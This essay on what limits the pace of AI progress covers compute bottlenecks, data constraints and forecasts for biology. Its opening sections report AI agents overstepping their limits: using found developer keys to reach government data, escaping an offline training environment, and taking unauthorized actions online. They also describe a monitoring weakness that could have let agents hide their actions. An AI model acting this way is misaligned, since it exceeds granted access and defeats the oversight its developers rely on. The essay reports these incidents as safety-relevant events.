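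In some milder incidents, which OpenAI disclosed in September, agents searching US government websites over the summer went beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that one group used developer keys it had found to access Department of Education data, but gathered only public information. Another copied freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

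### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran fewer experiments for a time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI later said that it restarted that run on 28 August. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still waiting for more secure systems.

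OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how many experiments it had lost. The only public dollar figure covers a small part of the total cost. Outside experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for the investigation had cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The new safeguards also make every later run more expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a fixed budget covers about a sixth fewer runs. Staff are also expected to stop a run if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't rule one out within 30 minutes.

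Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorized actions on the internet during tests, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if developers followed its safety guardrails.

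OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing what its agents had done on government websites. Later reports give a different cause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* attributes the pause to an agent that reached an outside chatbot while training in a supposedly offline environment. During the pause, OpenAI had other agents attack its defences. Its training systems were still connected to a few services, such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

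Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, but without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in training now use an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Stored pages may be enough for skills such as finding a fact, but they can't show how a real website or its owner would react to an agent's actions. The company has therefore given up one source of evidence about how its agents behave in the world. It plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve, but hasn't said how much they must improve.

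Outsiders could not confirm that the new defences work. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

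Anthropic's latest delay, by contrast, was a precaution, so it should not count as an experiment lost to actual harm. On 30 November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

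The same essay introduces a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and it will extend the delay to pre-training if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

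## What the limit implies for forecasts of AI progress

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training runs in 2026, they also paused part of their research. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will work, so they train models and compare the results. Each training run is an experiment, and the scarce input is computing power, or compute.

If a company sets aside a million chip-hours a month for research and a typical run takes 1,000, it can run 1,000 experiments a month. Better researchers, human or AI, can choose more informative runs, which raises b, or learn the same things from smaller runs, which raises r, but they can't get more chips by thinking alone.

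Forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of informative experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster while the supply of computer chips stays roughly fixed.

### Where the factor of six comes from

Suppose a company puts a million AI researchers to work but buys no new chips. To estimate how much faster its research would go, some forecasters borrow a formula that economists use for factories, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

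**Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The weight α measures the importance of compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is zero or higher, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if ρ is negative, a shortage of compute limits what labour can achieve.

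With equal weights (α = 0.5), ρ = −0.4 and compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes

**Y = (0.5 + 0.5 / L^0.4)^(−2.5).**

As labour grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Even unlimited research labour would speed up progress only about sixfold.

Epoch AI raised this objection, using an estimate of ρ from US manufacturing. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, he reports, which would put the maximum speed-up anywhere from about 2 to about 100. The formula gives these speed-ups when compute stays fixed and the two weights are equal:

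| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No maximum |

### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Davidson thinks estimates based on factories are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. In the data behind them, labour per unit of capital often varies only by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

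The limit also depends on how much time there is to adapt. A factory that doubles its workforce but not its machines is crowded at first, but its managers later find ways to use the extra people. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why long-run estimates of ρ are close to zero. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize their research in days or weeks.

Better algorithms also raise r directly. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments of that size on the same chips. They could also stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small ones.

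For these reasons Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion in which less than a year of software improvements has the same effect as using 100,000 times as much training compute. These estimates are judgements based partly on conversations with AI researchers. He says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table already shows a threefold gap when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

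A reader of the article objected to the starting point that both sides assume. If a company had today's chips and a single slow researcher, the same formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could make the work only a few times faster, which is absurd. The formula also treats its two inputs alike, so at ρ = −0.4 unlimited compute could speed up research only sixfold. Yet the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years.

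The factor of six therefore depends on how scarce each input is now. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that compute has a weight of about two-thirds in OpenAI's research. With that weight and ρ = −0.4, the maximum speed-up falls to 2.8. With a weight of one-third, it would be 16.

### How large an experiment has to be

Even without a fixed maximum, progress can slow because good ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research. If doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, the returns are above 1, and AI systems that replace researchers could keep accelerating their own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of these returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three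 areas of AI research.

These figures would be enough for an explosion if AI labour could replace every input to research. But if compute stays fixed and has a weight of two-thirds, then even at ρ = 0 research input grows only a third as fast as labour. The same estimates then give effective returns of between 0.4 and 0.63, and progress slows down.

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of historical data won't settle this, and that researchers should run experiments on research itself. In the historical record, companies added staff and chips largely together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In an experiment, a company could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team discovers. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A full test would be expensive, and only a few companies can afford a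 training run at the frontier.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how companies responded to prices. σ measures how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies have bought far more of it per employee. In the simpler of Whitfill and Wu's two models, this gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, so ρ is about 0.6 and there is no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. Their second model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. On that assumption, the price of an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests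 that researchers are a poor substitute for them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The opposite results come from the same 27 observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. A constant error in that ratio would not affect their estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

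Davidson argues against the second model. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

But the progress of that decade may have depended on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains they extrapolated for 2017 to 2023. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains in larger runs. If most future improvements are of this kind, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips will gain less from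 them and find them harder to detect in small tests.

Cunningham and colleagues mention another possible explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might find other methods. Nobody has shown how many such methods exist, so this part of the dispute is about B as well as r.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how scarcer chips would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It estimates that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by 45–50%. This result follows largely from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the point in dispute.

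Davidson's case also depends on AI systems picking much better experiments than people do. *TasteVal* (2026) was designed to compare AI systems with human experts on this. An AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. The system has 40 hours on one advanced chip, so a high score depends on how much it learns from each hour.

### The speed of AI research in 2026

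Cunningham and colleagues avoid the argument about ρ by asking how much a more capable model increases research effort, whatever the reason, and whether the increase is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. By one estimate, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that tripling efficiency again within a year takes three times as much effort as the last tripling. A 7-point gain would supply that effort if each point raised research effort by about 15%. If each point raised it by more, progress would accelerate without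 any other increase in effort.

The actual increase seems to have been smaller. In early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

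They consider the engineers' figure very likely too high. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs compute. On the other hand, an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent rise, and the effect of each point has probably been growing.

The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a threshold of 9% per point by assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold annual gain. Using that estimate and leaving their other assumptions unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7%. Their figure could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the returns to it are lower and the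 threshold is higher.

Two of the researchers write in a METR note (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading of such uncertain numbers. Their calculation is evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun, but it is much weaker evidence about the next few years.

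The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI systems do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 on the company's R&D Automation Index, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. AI either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

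Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's published chart of its researchers' AI use, in which the median researcher's daily use rises from close to $0 in February to roughly $600 in late August.

These numbers are large, but they measure L, not Y. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The index also depends on judgements about internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to rate AI work carries risks.

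Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions made by Claude and by its human researchers bears more directly on b. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This suggests AI systems are getting better at deciding what to try next, although Anthropic was assessing its own model. A better decision may also save anything from an hour to a month.

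Over several years, AI progress can also increase the supply of chips, because more capable systems earn money that pays for more hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) includes this loop in a simulation. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. No real economy can grow without limit, but the result shows that a forecast based on a fixed r may hold only until new factories and power plants are ready.

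### Learning other people's jobs

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to other work. A system can practise making programs faster inside a data centre, because a computer can quickly check the results. Cunningham and colleagues call such skills narrow and distinguish them from broad capabilities that matter across the economy. Narrow skills could drive a self-sustaining acceleration while broad capabilities improved much more slowly.

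Forethought argues in a 2026 article on data bottlenecks that AI systems would gain broad skills soon after becoming superhuman at AI research. Language models currently learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, and teaching them every job this way would take an enormous amount of data. But Forethought expects such systems to find learning algorithms that need no more data than a person does to reach the same skill.

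After that, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Forethought expects AI systems to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

The plan works only if a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks also works in other domains. Forethought points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, yet people use it to study physics. Developers could check in advance whether an algorithm developed on coding and mathematics can learn accounting software or an unfamiliar video game.

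Forethought accepts that some data problems would slow an intelligence explosion. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs that people wrote. If AI systems invented a replacement, they would have no such material and might at first understand the new design poorly. Models that surpass experts will also have no better human examples to learn from. But if these problems made every step 50% longer, a four-month step and the one-month step after it would take six months and one and a half months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. It is more worried about improvements that only work with more compute, which it thinks could prevent the explosion altogether.

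Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, predicts that automated research inside a data centre would produce systems that excel on tests but fail outside the data centre. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

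Reed mainly argues that people get good at most things only through practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most jobs. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code also learns to program. For most other work, the available text only describes or comments on the task. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

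Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. Customers' reactions to a new product don't exist until someone offers it to them, so a simulated market can only reproduce its makers' guesses. He therefore expects AI systems to acquire most skills through slow and expensive use in the economy. He warns that he makes bombastic claims, and describes his view of the data that companies have as partly a guess.

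Forethought's plan partly addresses this objection, because the recordings would create data that don't exist today. For an existing job, B is information that workers already have. An AI system can get it by watching and questioning them, without repeating all the experiments that originally produced it.

However, recordings are still only observations of what people did. If a sales team never lowers its prices, 300 years of video will not show how its customers react to a discount. The recordings may be enough to train a competent salesperson, but a system meant to outperform the whole profession has to try things nobody in them tried, and r then depends on how fast customers respond.

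Practice also helps only if the results are informative. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform much worse, and in some fields experienced practitioners are hardly better than novices. An intelligence analyst may face a different problem each time and never learn the right answer. Thinking faster or having more recordings would not supply those answers.

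Sotala nevertheless concludes that researchers know of no meaningful lower bound on the time an AI system would need to reach superhuman ability. The limit on learning time doesn't provide one either, because nobody has estimated B for a whole occupation. Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about how large B would remain after a system had learned everything it could inside a data centre.

Forethought's timetable also assumes that companies will share their data. Many refuse today because the data give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer more than the data are worth to their owners, or to train a separate model for each customer. But it also describes how a deal could fail. Suppose makers of bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year, and could earn $9 in total if all three sold their data to an AI company. If only two sold, the third would be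 the scarce supplier and could earn $4. Each has a reason to wait for the others to sell, even though all three could earn more than they do now by selling and splitting the gains. Such a delay would lower r even if there were no technical obstacle.

### Biology at ten times the speed

In science, much of the missing information isn't yet known to anyone. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives perhaps the best-known forecast of how fast AI could find it. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and predicts that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

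Amodei argues that such a system would not transform the world within days. He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, most of which correspond to quantities in the limit on learning time.

| Factor | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Limits r |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but few results from large accelerators | Leaves B large |
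| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors quickly spoil predictions of chaotic systems | Limits b |
| Constraints from people | Clinical trials need permission and volunteers | Lowers r |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Limits what anyone can build or measure |

He expects intelligence to make some of these obstacles avoidable over time. For example, researchers might develop laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He also argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that AI systems could make such discoveries at no less than ten times the present rate.

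If three phases of clinical trials take six years, 50 to 100 years is enough time for 8 to 16 full sequences of trials, each building on the last, while 5 to 10 years is enough for at most one. AI systems could run many trials in parallel, but that doesn't help when the design of one drug depends on how patients responded to an earlier one. For this forecast to come true, researchers would have to shorten the trials or learn most of what they need without them.

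Amodei thinks trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. The sample-size formula for the grower's fertiliser supports this, since doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. But if a treatment is meant to slow ageing over decades, even a very strong effect may take years to appear.

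The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. A program can quickly play millions of games against itself, but in most important work the feedback comes from the outside world, which takes longer. Organizations also have knowledge they never wrote down, and they need time to change how they work. When mistakes are dangerous, regulators and customers add more delays.

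Self-driving cars are one example. Developers had simulations and large amounts of recorded driving, but it still took them many years of gradually expanding tests on real roads to offer a driverless service.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Amodei that intelligence is not the only limit on progress. They disagree with him largely about r, particularly how much of the present delay comes from nature and how much from methods and rules that people or AI systems could change. The 2026 figures on AI research provide little evidence on this, because Claude's share of Anthropic's research could rise from 26% to 100% without making cells divide or patients recover any sooner.

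The car example also shows that spending more money can shorten the time needed to collect data. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take almost 14 years to cover that distance, while 1,400 cars would take about one year.
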